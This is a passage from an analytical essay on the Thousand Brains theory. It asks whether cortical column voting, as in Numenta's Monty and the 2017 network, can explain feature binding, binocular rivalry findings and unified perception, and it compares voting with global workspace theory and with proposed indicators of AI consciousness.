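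Adding up the scores is a simplification of Monty's rule. In Monty, each module adds an average of the votes it receives to its own scores. Suppose all the locations match, the modules start with the scores in the table, and no new sensations arrive. After one round of voting, modules 1 and 2 give the upright bowl the highest score, while module 3 gives it the same score as the inverted mug. After a second round, all three give the bowl the highest score.

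In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) analysed the same difficulty in courts and other groups. In a standard example, a defendant is liable only if she took a certain action and was obliged not to. One judge accepts both conditions, and the other two each accept a different one. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but a majority finds her not liable. The court can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it counts votes on the conditions or on the conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*). The three modules' first choices have the same structure. Two modules accept "it is a mug", two accept "it is upright", and only one accepts "it is an upright mug".

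List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of judgments from each member, gives all members equal weight, and decides every proposition in the same way, using only the members' judgments on that proposition. No such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments when the propositions are logically connected, as in the court example.

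Monty does not meet the last of these conditions, because the final support for "mug" depends on the pose each module pairs with it, not only on each module's support for "mug". Monty also uses graded scores, while the theorem is about yes-or-no judgments. The theorem therefore does not apply to Monty, but it shows what can go wrong when a system votes on each attribute separately. With a third attribute, the result could be a combination that no module ranks first. If three modules' first choices were a full upright mug, an empty inverted mug and an empty upright bowl, majority votes on each attribute would produce an empty upright mug.

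The consensus could still be wrong, since module 1 might have had the best view. But joint voting keeps the object and its pose together while the modules combine their evidence, and this is a form of binding.

### Would the brain hold one vote or several?

It is less clear that the neural theory has this advantage. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) write in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* that, besides voting on an object's identity, columns must agree on its state and its orientation relative to the body, and must account for the relative positions of their sensor patches. The paper leaves these additional requirements for further study.

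It does describe anatomy that might be relevant. Cells in layer 3, layer 5b and part of layer 6 send long axons to other columns, where they usually connect to the same layer. In the theory, layer 3 represents the object and layer 6b represents the sensor's orientation relative to it. If the columns voted separately in each layer, "mug" could win in one layer and "upright" in the other, even though the columns' combined evidence counted against an upright mug.

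This is an inference from the anatomy, and Hawkins and colleagues do not propose that the votes are independent. Connections within each column might prevent the problem. If a change of object in layer 3 quickly changed the orientation in layer 6b, a column's votes would always describe a combination that the column had evaluated as a whole. The brain would need some such link to bind object and pose as Monty does.

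### Where the look and the feel of a cup meet

Hawkins and colleagues call their 2019 proposal "a decentralized model of sensor fusion" because no single column models both how a cup looks and how it feels. If the cup is white and warm, only the visual columns represent the white and only the touch columns represent the warmth, even after the columns vote. This raises the question of what connects the two.

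If the columns agree on an object's pose as well as its identity, "white" in one model and "warm" in another can refer to the same spot on the same cup. It would then be correct to assign both features to one object, and this agreement could be the basis of what Bayne and Chalmers call object unity. But a person can also reach for the cup because it is both white and warm, which requires some process in the brain to use the two models together.

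In the 2025 account, a lower column passes a higher one the identity of the object it has recognised, but nothing else from its model of that object. When a column in V1 recognises a logo, the column above it registers a logo at the current location on the cup. A region above both vision and touch would likewise receive only the identity "cup" from each, so it could not bind the cup's whiteness to its warmth unless that information arrived by another route.

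Prediction is another possibility. Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which activity in V1 drove activity in S1, the first touch area, when S1 had no sensory input of its own. They say voting explains this. If so, seeing a cup could activate the touch columns' models of it, including how the cup should feel. But this explanation does not fit the 2017 model, in which votes cannot make cells fire. Even if it is right, the expected warmth would still be in the touch columns and the white in the visual ones.

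### Two cups

When a person looks at a cup on a shelf while holding an identical cup behind their back, their visual and touch columns should all recognise a cup, but they should not treat the two as the same cup. If the columns vote only on the object's identity, as in the 2017 model, they will all support one another. The white of the cup on the shelf could then be bound to the warmth of the cup in the hand, an illusory conjunction across the senses.

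Monty's votes should distinguish the cups, because they include position and the two sensors are too far apart to be on one cup. Location therefore binds features in Monty much as it does in Treisman's theory, by grouping those in the same place on the same object. Monty can compare positions for all its modules at once, without attending to one object at a time, if every sensor's position is available in the shared body-centred coordinates.

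Several objects would still cause trouble, because Monty's voting rule assumes that all the voting modules are sensing the same thing. If two mugs stand side by side and one module senses each, the two correct hypotheses give each other no support. But if Monty has also learned a larger object, such as a wide pan, with suitable surfaces in both places, the modules' hypotheses about the pan do support each other. Voting would then favour one large object over two small ones. This follows from the published algorithm, but the tests by Leadholm and colleagues could not reveal it because they used isolated objects.

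To avoid this error, the modules would need information about which of them share an object before they vote, and the obvious way to get it is to recognise the objects. Human vision may avoid this circularity by using simpler cues. Prinzmetal asked people to look for a plus sign in briefly flashed displays of two lines of circles. In some displays, one circle contained a vertical bar and another a horizontal bar. Participants reported a plus that wasn't there on 22% of trials when both circles were in the same line and on 15% when they were in different lines, although the bars were equally far apart. With two bars of the same orientation, which could not form a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%.

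The visual system thus appears to divide a display into groups and to combine features mostly within each group. Columns could do something similar if each gave more weight to votes from columns whose patches belonged to the same group as its own. Different groups could then settle on different objects. The grouping would have to happen before or alongside voting, because agreement alone cannot show which columns ought to agree.

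### From objects to a scene

If the grouping works, the columns that sense a cup correctly settle on "cup", and those that sense the table under it correctly settle on "table". But the person sees a cup standing on a table, and neither consensus includes that relation. Even perfect voting about the objects therefore leaves it unexplained.

One reply is that the objects' positions are all in the same coordinates. If Monty places a cup 40 centimetres in front of the body and 10 to the right, and a book 40 centimetres in front and 20 to the left, they are 30 centimetres apart. Any component that receives both positions can calculate this distance. Shared coordinates could therefore provide the common space that spatial unity requires. But they leave the relation between the objects implicit, because the two positions determine the distance even if no component has calculated it.

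In the brain, this common space might be in the "where" pathway. Damage to this pathway can leave people unable to reach for an object they can identify, while damage to the "what" pathway impairs recognition. Hawkins and colleagues propose that columns in "what" regions represent locations relative to an object, and those in "where" regions represent locations relative to the body. A "where" region could then guide the hand to a place without representing what is there.

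But this division brings back the binding problem on a larger scale. With a cup on the right and a book on the left, the "what" regions represent a cup and a book, and the "where" regions represent something on each side. The brain still has to work out which object is where. Monty avoids this problem because its messages contain both the object and its pose. The neural theory needs an equivalent, which is part of what the 2025 paper leaves open when it says that columns must agree on orientation and sensor position.

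#### Models of arrangements

Another reply is that some columns model how objects are arranged. In 2019, Hawkins and colleagues predicted the existence of "displacement cells", which would compare a location in one object's reference frame with the same physical location in another's. The set of active cells would identify both objects and their relative position, such as a particular logo on a particular part of a cup. A chain of these displacements could describe a scene. Five would be enough to fix the layout of six objects, rather than one for each of the 15 possible pairs.

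A single displacement cannot describe every arrangement, because a logo may bend in the middle or grow larger towards one end. In 2025, Hawkins and colleagues therefore proposed that the brain learns such relations one location at a time. A higher column learns which part of the cup carries the logo, and its feedback to the lower column predicts which part of the logo will be there. The thalamus receives signals about the orientation of both objects and computes the angle between them.

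In the same way, a breakfast table could be a "parent" object with a cup and a plate as its "children". This goes further than shared coordinates, because a column would explicitly represent how the objects are arranged. It should work well for familiar layouts. A cup on an unfamiliar table has no stored parent model, but Hawkins and colleagues say a person can learn a new combination of known objects in a few glances. Many parent columns would each have their own model of the table, so they would have to vote on the scene just as other columns vote on the cup.

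The proposal treats a scene as a large object, but experience does not seem to work that way. A car and a tree beside it, for example, have spatial unity without object unity. The same kind of column model might underlie both objects and scenes, but then the theory needs something else to explain why they seem different.

#### Shifting attention

The theory also relies on attention to relate objects to one another. In the 2019 account, a column learns that a logo is on a cup by switching attention between them. With each switch, its grid cells move to the reference frame of the newly attended object, and its displacement cells register where that object is relative to the last one. In the 2025 account, shifting attention lets two regions cover many levels of detail. The higher region might represent a dog while the lower one represents its head, and a moment later the higher region might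 represent the head while the lower one represents an eye. Hawkins and colleagues call the mechanism of these shifts "poorly understood", but suggest that feedback to the thalamus selects which input the columns process.

A few columns could explore a very complex scene like this, but only one piece at a time. Once the higher region has moved on to the head, it no longer represents the dog. Treisman's experiments suggest roughly how long a full survey might take. When people searched for a green T among green Hs and brown Ts, each extra letter they had to reject added about 60 milliseconds. At that rate, attending to ten objects in turn would take 0.6 seconds. Some combinations of features are much quicker to find, so the time per item varies. But as Treisman points out, people seem to be aware of an organised scene the moment they open their eyes.

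Either the brain keeps the earlier results while attention moves on, or people overestimate how much of a scene they have bound together at once. Columns outside the focus of attention might store some of these results, because each could keep representing its object while the object stayed under its patch. Votes could help keep those representations accurate. But to perceive the scene as a whole, the brain would also need to relate the objects that different groups of columns represent, and agreement within each group does not do that.

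## Does the agreed answer match what people consciously perceive?

Hawkins claims that people are conscious of the result of the vote and cannot perceive the other activity in their columns. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast about his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he said, "We are only consciously able to perceive the voting."

His example was looking at a water bottle. His eyes move about three times a second, and each movement brings completely new input into the cortex, so cells in his columns switch on and off. The activity of the voting cells stays the same because the columns still agree that there is a water bottle about two feet away, in a certain pose. He sees a steady bottle and does not notice the changing input, so his experience matches the activity of the voting cells. He also argued that activity confined to one column cannot reach language or memory, while the long-range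 connections make the result of the vote available to both. He estimated that people are unaware of 95% or even 98% of what happens in their brains.

Hawkins has a separate account of awareness itself. According to Closer To Truth's summary, he holds that a brain is aware because it continuously stores and recalls memories of its own recent states.

The argument about language and memory concerns access consciousness, and it is incomplete even as an account of that. In the 2025 theory of Hawkins and colleagues, cells in layer 6a send lower regions a signal for a location on an object, and cells in layer 5a send higher regions a copy of each motor command. These signals also leave the column, but they are not votes. If people perceive only the votes, then leaving the column is not enough to make activity conscious.

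Colour is a bigger difficulty. Someone who looks at the bottle sees both that it is a bottle and that its cap is blue, but votes carry no colour information in either the 2017 network or Monty. Taken literally, Hawkins's claim implies that people should recognise the bottle without seeing the blue. He could reply that some columns treat the blue cap as an object in its own right, or that votes in the brain carry more information than votes in the models. The problem disappears if the claim is only that when people perceive something *as* a particular object in a particular pose, their percept matches the outcome of the vote.

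### What the claim predicts

The water bottle cannot test even the narrower claim, because the object and the percept both stay the same. A better test keeps the stimulus constant while the percept changes.

The theory implies a prediction for cases in which the percept changes but the incoming features do not, although Hawkins and colleagues do not state it. If people perceive the result of the vote, the result must change when the percept does. The cells that carry votes in each column, which are in layers 3, 5b and part of 6, must then change their activity. Cells in layer 4 respond to the incoming features, so they can continue as before.

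The theory says that columns in V1 and V2 vote on whole objects, so it predicts that voting cells in these early regions also follow the percept, at least when the object is small enough for the cells' connections to span it.

### Two images, one percept

Binocular rivalry provides the right conditions for testing this. Researchers show each eye a different image in the same place, such as left-tilted lines to one eye and right-tilted lines to the other. People usually see one image for a few seconds, then the other, and keep alternating, although both remain in front of them.

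The 2017 voting rule only partly accounts for this. A V1 column whose cells respond mainly to one eye would receive driving input from only one image, so left-eye and right-eye columns would keep disagreeing. Votes could decide the answer only in columns that receive input from both eyes. Even there, once the columns had settled on one image, their votes would keep supporting it, and nothing in the rule would make them switch.

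To produce rivalry, the network would need at least two additions. One is inhibition between columns, so that a column can silence a neighbour that has its own driving input. The other is something like adaptation, in which cells respond less after being active for a while, so the suppressed image can return.

In *Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?* (2023), Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues recorded from V1 in two monkeys while one eye saw a grating for 0.8 seconds before a different grating appeared in the other eye. In this arrangement the new image reliably dominates for about a second. The cells responded more strongly than they did when the second grating matched the first, which is evidence against some theorists' proposal that rivalry starts when activity drops across V1 as a whole. The researchers did find some support for a role for adaptation. They suggest that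 it weakens only the cells tuned to the first image and the first eye, and that this imbalance starts the rivalry.

### How many cells follow the percept?

In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (1996), Leopold and Logothetis trained two monkeys to press levers to report which way a grating was tilted. To check the monkeys' answers, they mixed periods of rivalry with periods in which both eyes saw the same grating. The monkeys reported the tilt correctly in more than 95% of these checks. During rivalry, the lengths of the periods they reported had the same distribution as in people, which would be unlikely if they were pressing at random.

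The researchers recorded from 101 cells. In V1 and V2, which they could not clearly tell apart, the activity of 6 out of 33 cells (18%) changed with the monkey's report. In V4, a later area, the activity of 26 out of 68 cells (38%) did. Only 12 of those 26 V4 cells fired most when the monkey saw the cell's preferred orientation. Another six fired most when that orientation was suppressed, and the other eight had shown no preference when both eyes saw the same grating. Most cells in every area kept responding to their preferred grating when the monkey reported seeing the other one.

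The proportion of cells that follow the percept is much higher further along the pathway for recognising objects. In 1997, David Sheinberg and Nikos Logothetis recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, using pictures of objects instead of gratings. *In the brain of the beholder* (Pizzuti, Gulban and colleagues, 2025) puts the proportion there at about 90%. *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* reports that researchers have detected no such cells in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to V1.

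These figures fit poorly with a vote in which V1 and V2 count as much as other areas. In the theory, only some cells in a column vote, and Leopold and Logothetis did not know which layers their cells were in, so the cells that failed to follow the percept might not be voting cells. But if even a third of the 33 early cells voted, at least five of those 11 failed to follow the percept.

The theory may explain why the proportion of cells that follow the percept rises from one level to the next. Layer 3 sends the identity of the object it has recognised to layer 4 of the next region. If columns at one level partly settle the conflict, the next level receives input that already favours one image, so even its layer 4 cells will tend to follow the percept. After several levels, almost all the cells could do so. However, this explanation doesn't depend on voting, because the proportion would rise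 in the same way in any hierarchy that gradually filters out the losing image.

One other result does fit the voting rule. All but one of the cells whose activity changed with the percept responded to both eyes. Under the rule, votes could change a cell's response only if both images could provide it with driving input. Leopold and Logothetis concluded more broadly that the competition is between representations of the two images at several levels, not between cells that each serve one eye.

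### Why brain scans show more in V1

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen. Carlson and colleagues note that its signal in V1 changes strongly with the percept, although fewer than a quarter of the cells there do. *Contextual Modulation of Feedforward Inputs to Primary Visual Cortex* cites an experiment in which researchers took both kinds of measurement in the same monkeys and found the same mismatch, so a difference between species cannot fully explain it.

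One possible reason is that the MRI signal partly reflects the input arriving at a cell's synapses, whether or not the cell fires. In the 2017 model, votes arrive at synapses but cannot make a cell fire by themselves. The MRI signal in V1 could therefore include votes that reach V1 columns without changing their answers. Feedback from higher regions would have the same effect, though, and MRI alone cannot separate the two.

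Scanners with very strong magnets can at least show which cortical layers are involved. In *Hierarchical and fine-scale mechanisms of binocular rivalry for conscious perception*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023) scanned 12 people at a resolution of 0.8 millimetres while a red grating in one eye competed with a green one in the other. Participants pressed buttons to report whether they saw red, green or a mixture. In a "replay" condition, the researchers showed one eye's image at a time, in the sequence the participant had reported during rivalry, so the percept was similar but the stimulus itself changed.

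Bands of V1 that preferred one eye became more active when the participant saw that eye's image. This effect was about 40% as large in rivalry as in replay. In replay the effect was strongest in the middle of the cortex, where signals from the thalamus arrive, but in rivalry it shifted towards the surface. The ratio of the rivalry effect to the replay effect was highest in the superficial layers, which include layer 3.

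Qian and colleagues also measured the extent to which different parts of V1 favoured the same eye at the same moment. Relative to replay, this synchrony was greater in the superficial and deep layers than in the middle one. The voting account predicts this pattern because the voting connections bypass the middle layer.

Feedback from higher regions complicates the test because it also ends mainly in the superficial and deep layers, which is why the researchers expected the pattern. They attribute the competition to inhibition between neighbouring bands for the left and right eyes. Such inhibition is one of the two additions the 2017 network would need, and it works in the opposite way to a vote, which supports other columns.

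They attribute the synchrony to feedback from the intraparietal sulcus, a region towards the back of the brain that helps direct attention. Activity there indicated which eye was dominant during rivalry but not during replay, although participants pressed the same buttons in both. In a statistical model of the connections, rivalry also strengthened this region's influence on V2 and V2's influence on V1, but weakened V1's influence on V2. Such models infer direction from the timing and pattern of activity, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that interferes with the feedback. *Feedforward and feedback population dynamics during binocular conflict in mouse visual cortex* (2025) found that signals in feedback fibres to V1 also alternated in mice during conflict between the eyes.

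The Thousand Brains theory does include feedback. Hawkins and colleagues propose that a higher column can bias many lower columns towards perceiving one object. But this mechanism is separate from voting among equals. If feedback mainly determines the outcome of rivalry, then the columns in V1 agree largely because a higher region has biased them towards the same answer.

In the published version of the study, *Mesoscale cortical mechanisms of perceptual conflict resolution in binocular rivalry* (2025), Qian, Zhang and colleagues add that the feedback synchronises the competition even when people are unaware of which eye's image they are seeing. Large parts of V1 thus come to favour one eye, but the person sees a red grating without being aware that it is shown to the left eye. Many columns can evidently agree on an answer that the person is not conscious of.

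### An ambiguous figure

Rivalry is unusual because the two eyes receive conflicting images. Ambiguous figures can have two interpretations even when both eyes see the same thing. Pizzuti and colleagues used one in which two squares appear at opposite corners of an imaginary rectangle, then at the other two corners, in a repeating sequence. People see the squares move either side to side or up and down, and the direction occasionally switches although the sequence stays the same.

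The researchers scanned nine people at the same fine resolution. In the motion area hMT+, clusters of columns that preferred horizontal motion were more active when people saw horizontal motion, and clusters that preferred vertical motion were more active when they saw vertical motion. In V1, the places that represent both empty paths between the squares became slightly more active, whichever way the squares seemed to move.

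The higher area therefore represented the perceived direction, but V1 did not, at least in those places. This tests voting less severely than rivalry does, because no stimulus fell on the empty paths, and in the 2017 model votes alone could not activate the columns there. The result still counts against the idea that every region joins the agreement, because people saw motion along the paths that those parts of V1 represent.

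The recordings and scans suggest that agreement is concentrated in higher regions. Early regions take part less, mainly through their superficial layers and perhaps influenced by feedback. This pattern is compatible with a theory in which columns vote, but it makes early columns much less important to the percept than they would be in a vote among thousands of equal models.

### Wholes, patches and waves

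Rivalry also shows how local results combine across an image. In 1996 Ilona Kovács and colleagues used two pictures, a monkey's face and a jungle scene with text on it. *On the Art of Binocular Rivalry* describes how they rearranged the pictures into patchworks, so that each eye saw pieces of both. Some of the time, people saw the complete face or the complete text, which meant combining pieces from both eyes. If the eyes simply took turns, people would see one patchwork and then the other.

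This is the most favourable result for the voting account. Suppose each column covers one piece of the image and receives part of the face from one eye and part of the text from the other, so that it has driving input for both pictures. Columns that represent the face support one another regardless of which eye supplied their piece, and so do columns that represent the text. A majority for either picture could bring the remaining columns into agreement, and together they would represent the whole picture even though no single column received all of it.

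But higher regions again seem to be involved. Buckthought, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Interocular Grouping in Perceptual Rivalry Localized with fMRI*, found that additional cortical areas became active when people grouped pieces from the two eyes. The same paper describes another kind of rivalry in which the two images switch rapidly between the eyes but people still experience slow alternations, so the competitors in that case cannot simply be the two eyes.

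People often see a mosaic, with parts of each eye's image in different places, instead of a single image. This is called *piecemeal rivalry*. It is more common with large images, so Leopold and Logothetis kept their gratings to about one degree across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Qian and colleagues gave participants a separate button for mixed percepts.

On the voting account, the columns have not reached a general consensus when someone sees a mosaic. Columns responding to one part of the image have settled on red and those responding to another part on green. People see a patchwork at such moments, but they should see nothing definite if they were conscious only of an answer shared by all the columns. Hawkins could say that each patch has its own local consensus and that people perceive all of them. This seems reasonable, but it means that one visual experience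 can include the results of several votes that disagree.

If that experience is phenomenally unified, as it seems to be to those who have it, phenomenal unity does not require general agreement. Bayne and Chalmers's distinction between coherence and unity applies here, because the person sees the red patch and the green patch side by side even though they don't fit together as parts of one grating. Something other than the agreement within each patch must explain why the person sees them together.

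Patches can also grow. Hugh Wilson, Randolph Blake and Sang-Hun Lee reported in 2001 that dominance spreads across an image as a wave. They showed each eye a different ring-shaped pattern. While the observer saw only one ring, they briefly raised the contrast at one point on the other. That part became visible first, and the rest followed around the ring. The timing suggested that the wave moved across the surface of V1 at a steady speed.

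We would expect a wave if columns voted mainly with their neighbours. Each column that changed its answer would add support for the new image in the columns beside it, so the change would spread outwards. It would take time to reach distant columns, so nearby patches should agree more closely than distant ones.

In *Recurrent processes synchronize local competitions into coherent perception in binocular rivalry*, Yan, Qian and Zhang found instead that synchrony between separate patches did not depend on how far apart they were in the cortex, but depended strongly on attention and on whether people were aware of the images. The two results might describe different processes, with local connections spreading a change within one continuous pattern and feedback coordinating separate patches. But in voting as Hawkins and colleagues describe it, neither attention nor awareness helps bring about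 agreement. If awareness helps to synchronise the patches, it cannot be only a result of their agreement.

### Would a match show that voting causes experience?

Even if better recordings found, in every region, voting cells that followed the percept perfectly, there would be at least three possible explanations. The vote could produce the percept. Some other process could produce the percept and then influence the voting cells through feedback. Or a third process, such as a shift of attention, could change both. Measuring when each change occurs would help distinguish these explanations, but a process can come first without being the cause.

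Activity that matches an animal's lever press may reflect the decision to press rather than what the animal perceives. This seems to matter little in V1. *Contextual Modulation of Feedforward Inputs to Primary Visual Cortex* notes that single-cell effects there are about the same size whether or not the animal reports what it sees, and even when it is anaesthetised. If anaesthetised animals have no visual experience, competition in V1 can suppress one eye's image without the animal perceiving the other eye's image. Voting might likewise continue without experience, unless something distinguishes a conscious vote from an unconscious one.

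Rivalry is also limited as a test because people are conscious both when they see red and when they see green. Rivalry experiments can therefore show what selects the content of an experience, but they provide much less evidence about why there is an experience at all. Even if voting chose the grating that people saw, some other process might be needed to make that content conscious.

A more direct test would disable the long-range connections in layer 3 during rivalry, while leaving the input from the eyes and the feedback from higher regions intact. If voting joins local results into a single image, the animal should see complete pictures for shorter periods and mosaics more often. If feedback joins them instead, the animal should see complete pictures about as often as before.

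## Would voting count as a global workspace?

Global workspace theory is an account of why people are conscious of what they see, a question that rivalry experiments leave open. Its main claim is that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. If voting made information available in this way, agreement among columns could produce access unity, because a person could use several pieces of information together for report, reasoning and action. Otherwise, a thousand-brains system would need something else to produce access unity.

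Few writers have compared the two theories. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), a workshop report, also includes Hawkins's view that the output of the votes is what people are conscious of. The closest to a direct comparison is probably *Part III — The Scientific Models*, a chapter of a self-published book, which treats agreement among columns as a blueprint for unified experience. It describes the columns as voting to create "a unified global representation". In both published versions of voting, however, each column keeps its own representation, and there is no global one. A contributor to *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a thread on Numenta's forum, similarly argued that the votes reach each column as context for its own input, and that only an outside observer interprets them as having a result.

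### Competition and broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes a passage in which he attributes consciousness to "a distributed society of specialists" with a shared working memory, the global workspace, whose contents can reach the whole system. The specialists are processes rather than brain regions, and they do most of their work in parallel and unconsciously. They compete for the workspace because "only one consistent content can be dominant at any given moment".

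*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates the competition with a well-known experiment. Observers watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Many failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. On Baars's theory, the instruction to count occupies the workspace and reaches all the specialists, which favors information about the passes. Information about the gorilla can lose the competition and remain unconscious.

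The global workspace design is older than the theory of consciousness that uses it. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, trace it to a speech-recognition program that Allen Newell and colleagues developed in the 1970s. The program combined many sources of incomplete evidence through a shared "blackboard", and it recognised nearly 1,000 words despite echoes, mumbling and background noise. Column voting also combines incomplete evidence from many sources, but it does so without a shared blackboard.

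Baars and colleagues compare a broadcast in the brain to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because nobody can know in advance who will need to respond. Each person interprets the alarm according to local conditions. A broadcast likewise reaches specialized parts of the brain that did not help produce the information, and they may use it in very different ways.

### Ignition

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed a neuronal version of the theory. Baars had first linked the workspace mainly to the thalamus, but *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* emphasises long connections within the cortex, especially between the prefrontal cortex and parts of the parietal and cingulate cortices. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) still describe the workspace as a specific circuit that evolved for flexible sharing. At any moment,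 a small part of what the brain is processing becomes available to talk about, keep in mind, combine with other thoughts and act on.

*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* gives three conditions for a visual stimulus to become conscious in this model. Cells in the visual cortex must explicitly represent the stimulus's features. Their activity must be strong and long-lasting enough to reach a second stage of processing, which involves parietal and prefrontal regions. Signals moving up from the visual areas and top-down attention must then "ignite" coherent, self-sustaining activity that spreads through the brain.

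Ignition is meant to be nearly all-or-none. *The Ignition Index* (2026) expresses this with a formula for the probability that a stimulus of strength s causes ignition:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s − s₀)))

Here s₀ is the threshold and β determines how abrupt the change is. With a threshold of 0.5 and a β of 40, raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the probability from about 2% to 98%. If β is 4, the same change increases it only from 40% to 60%. An abrupt change requires a shared medium for broadcast, inhibition between competitors, recurrent activity that amplifies itself above the threshold, and limited capacity.

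Several experiments support this picture. In 2007 Antoine Del Cul and colleagues found an abrupt change of this kind in electrical activity from the prefrontal cortex, more than 270 milliseconds after a stimulus. In 2018 Bram van Vugt and colleagues trained monkeys to look in one direction if they saw a faint stimulus and in another if they didn't. Activity in early visual areas indicated whether the stimulus was present, while late prefrontal activity matched what the monkeys reported, even when they reported a stimulus that wasn't there.

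In 2012, Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues tested macaques with a form of binocular rivalry. Most of the cells they recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex followed the image the monkey presumably saw. The monkeys watched passively, so preparing a response cannot explain the result. This finding extends the pattern in which cells follow the percept more often in higher regions than in V1.

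These results don't settle the matter. Dueweke (2025), in *Landmark experiment sheds new light on the origins of consciousness*, reports that a large joint test challenged both global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Global workspace theory is also mainly about access consciousness. Some philosophers extend it to phenomenal consciousness, but this relies on the further claim that the two coincide.

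### Are columns specialised modules?

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 features that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which describes their work, they concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. Their journal paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses such indicators to adjust confidence, so a system does not simply pass or fail. Four of them come from global workspace theory, and each adds to the one before:

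- Specialised systems, or modules, can work in parallel.
- A workspace of limited capacity creates a bottleneck, so attention has to select what enters it.
- The workspace broadcasts its contents to all the modules.
- Attention depends on the current state of the system, which allows the workspace to query modules one after another during a complex task.

Columns and learning modules clearly work in parallel. They are less obviously specialised, because the Thousand Brains theory holds that they all use the same algorithm. But Butlin, Long and colleagues don't require modules to use different algorithms or to have functions assigned before training. A visual module and a touch module would probably count as specialised because they receive different input and learn different models.

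Modules could also differ in how fast they learn. The Thousand Brains Project suggests that a low-level module might slowly learn general patterns in its input while a higher-level one quickly builds temporary models of its surroundings, as a kind of short-term memory.

Monty therefore meets the first condition, at least weakly. But while the human brain also has processes for language, planning and judging what matters, Monty's learning modules all do much the same job of modelling and recognising objects. This limits what a broadcast could achieve, because a broadcast is most useful when its receivers can do different things with it.

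### No limit on the number of answers

Voting doesn't force modules to compete for limited space. Each module sends its plausible hypotheses to every module it is connected to, and all modules can send at once. Adding modules increases the total number of votes the system can handle.

*Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) proposes an AI design in which the workspace can be about as large as one module's representation, or somewhat larger, but must be much smaller than all the representations combined. For example, if ten modules each describe their input with 100 numbers, a workspace of 1,000 numbers could hold everything, but one of 150 would have to leave most of that information out.

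Voting can reduce thousands of hypotheses to one by ruling out those that the evidence counts against. This differs from a bottleneck, where hypotheses would drop out for lack of room. If one group of columns senses a cup and another senses a book, both groups can reach an answer at the same time. Inhibition does limit how many cells can fire in a column of the 2017 network, but each column has its own limit, so a column that settles on "cup" doesn't reduce the room for "book" in other columns.

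The two theories therefore have different implications for a table with ten objects on it. Ten groups of columns could recognise all ten in parallel if each object covered enough columns and the groups did not interfere with one another. A workspace could not hold all ten at once, since Baars and colleagues put its capacity at one to four unrelated items.

Perception may involve both voting and a global workspace. If many groups of columns recognised letters in parallel but only a few of their answers could enter a workspace, that would explain why people in Sperling's experiment could report most of any one row but not the whole grid. But the letters may instead have faded from memory during the report, so the result doesn't prove that a workspace exists.

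### Who can use a vote?

*Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (2025) gives an example of what a broadcast can do. A visual module processing edges and other simple features receives a broadcast that the scene is outdoors, that several people are probably present, and that the task is to judge the expressions of particular people. The module can then re-evaluate its earlier output using this information, including the task, which it could not have inferred from edges alone.

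A vote is much more limited. It contains no colour, and it can only change the receiver's support for hypotheses the receiver already has. A module that has never learned cups can't use a vote for "cup". A module that has learned cups but is sensing the table can't use it either, because the vote is about a different object, so the module doesn't learn from it that a cup is on the table.

If each column votes with only a few others, as Hawkins suggests in the passage markNZed quotes, information about the cup could reach the rest of the cortex only if columns relayed it. But a column's votes describe its own hypotheses, so a column that senses the table would not pass on a vote for the cup. The information would tend to stay within the group of columns sensing the cup.

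Even within one group of columns, a vote does not make the cup's colour available to every column. This counts against the possible defence that each group is a small workspace of its own. Butlin, Long and colleagues do accept that it is unclear what the theory implies about systems with several workspaces, or with workspaces that connect only some of the modules. Hawkins also claims that language and memory can use the result of the vote. Since neither is one of the columns sensing the cup, this would require connections that do more than carry votes.

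### Querying modules in turn

The last indicator concerns tasks with several steps. Suppose someone is looking for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen. This goal, held in the workspace, directs a visual search for cupboards. When the person sees several, that information enters the workspace and prompts recall of where people usually keep mugs, which then guides the hand. At each step, the contents of the workspace help determine which process contributes next.

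Column consensus is a set of compatible scores in separate modules. Unlike in a global workspace, no process reads these scores together to decide which module to query.

Monty does have more limited forms of control that depend on its current state. Goria explains that each module tracks how quickly the evidence for its best hypothesis is growing. If the growth stalls, the module samples new hypotheses for a few steps, but this affects only its own search.

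The hierarchy comes closer to what the indicator requires. According to the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, a high-level module can divide an abstract goal into simpler goals for lower-level modules. One module's state can then direct the work of several others. But the high-level module can direct only the modules it has suitable connections to, while a workspace could recruit any module with relevant knowledge.

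### Does settling on an answer resemble ignition?

Voting clearly meets only the first of the four indicators. Butlin, Long and colleagues did not make ignition a separate indicator, but it could still be a point of similarity, because columns can move quickly from many possible answers to one. In the 2017 network, this can happen in a single step, when the cells with the most support fire and inhibit the others. The network therefore has competitive inhibition, one of the requirements for ignition.

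But activity spreads during ignition, while voting tends to reduce it. Votes in the 2017 network can't activate a column that has no sensory evidence, and activity becomes sparser as the columns rule out candidates. Baars and colleagues report that conscious stimuli usually cause stronger and more widespread activity than comparable unconscious ones. Both could be true if activity becomes sparser in the voting layers while the result spreads to other regions. Ignition would then be a separate process that follows or accompanies the vote.

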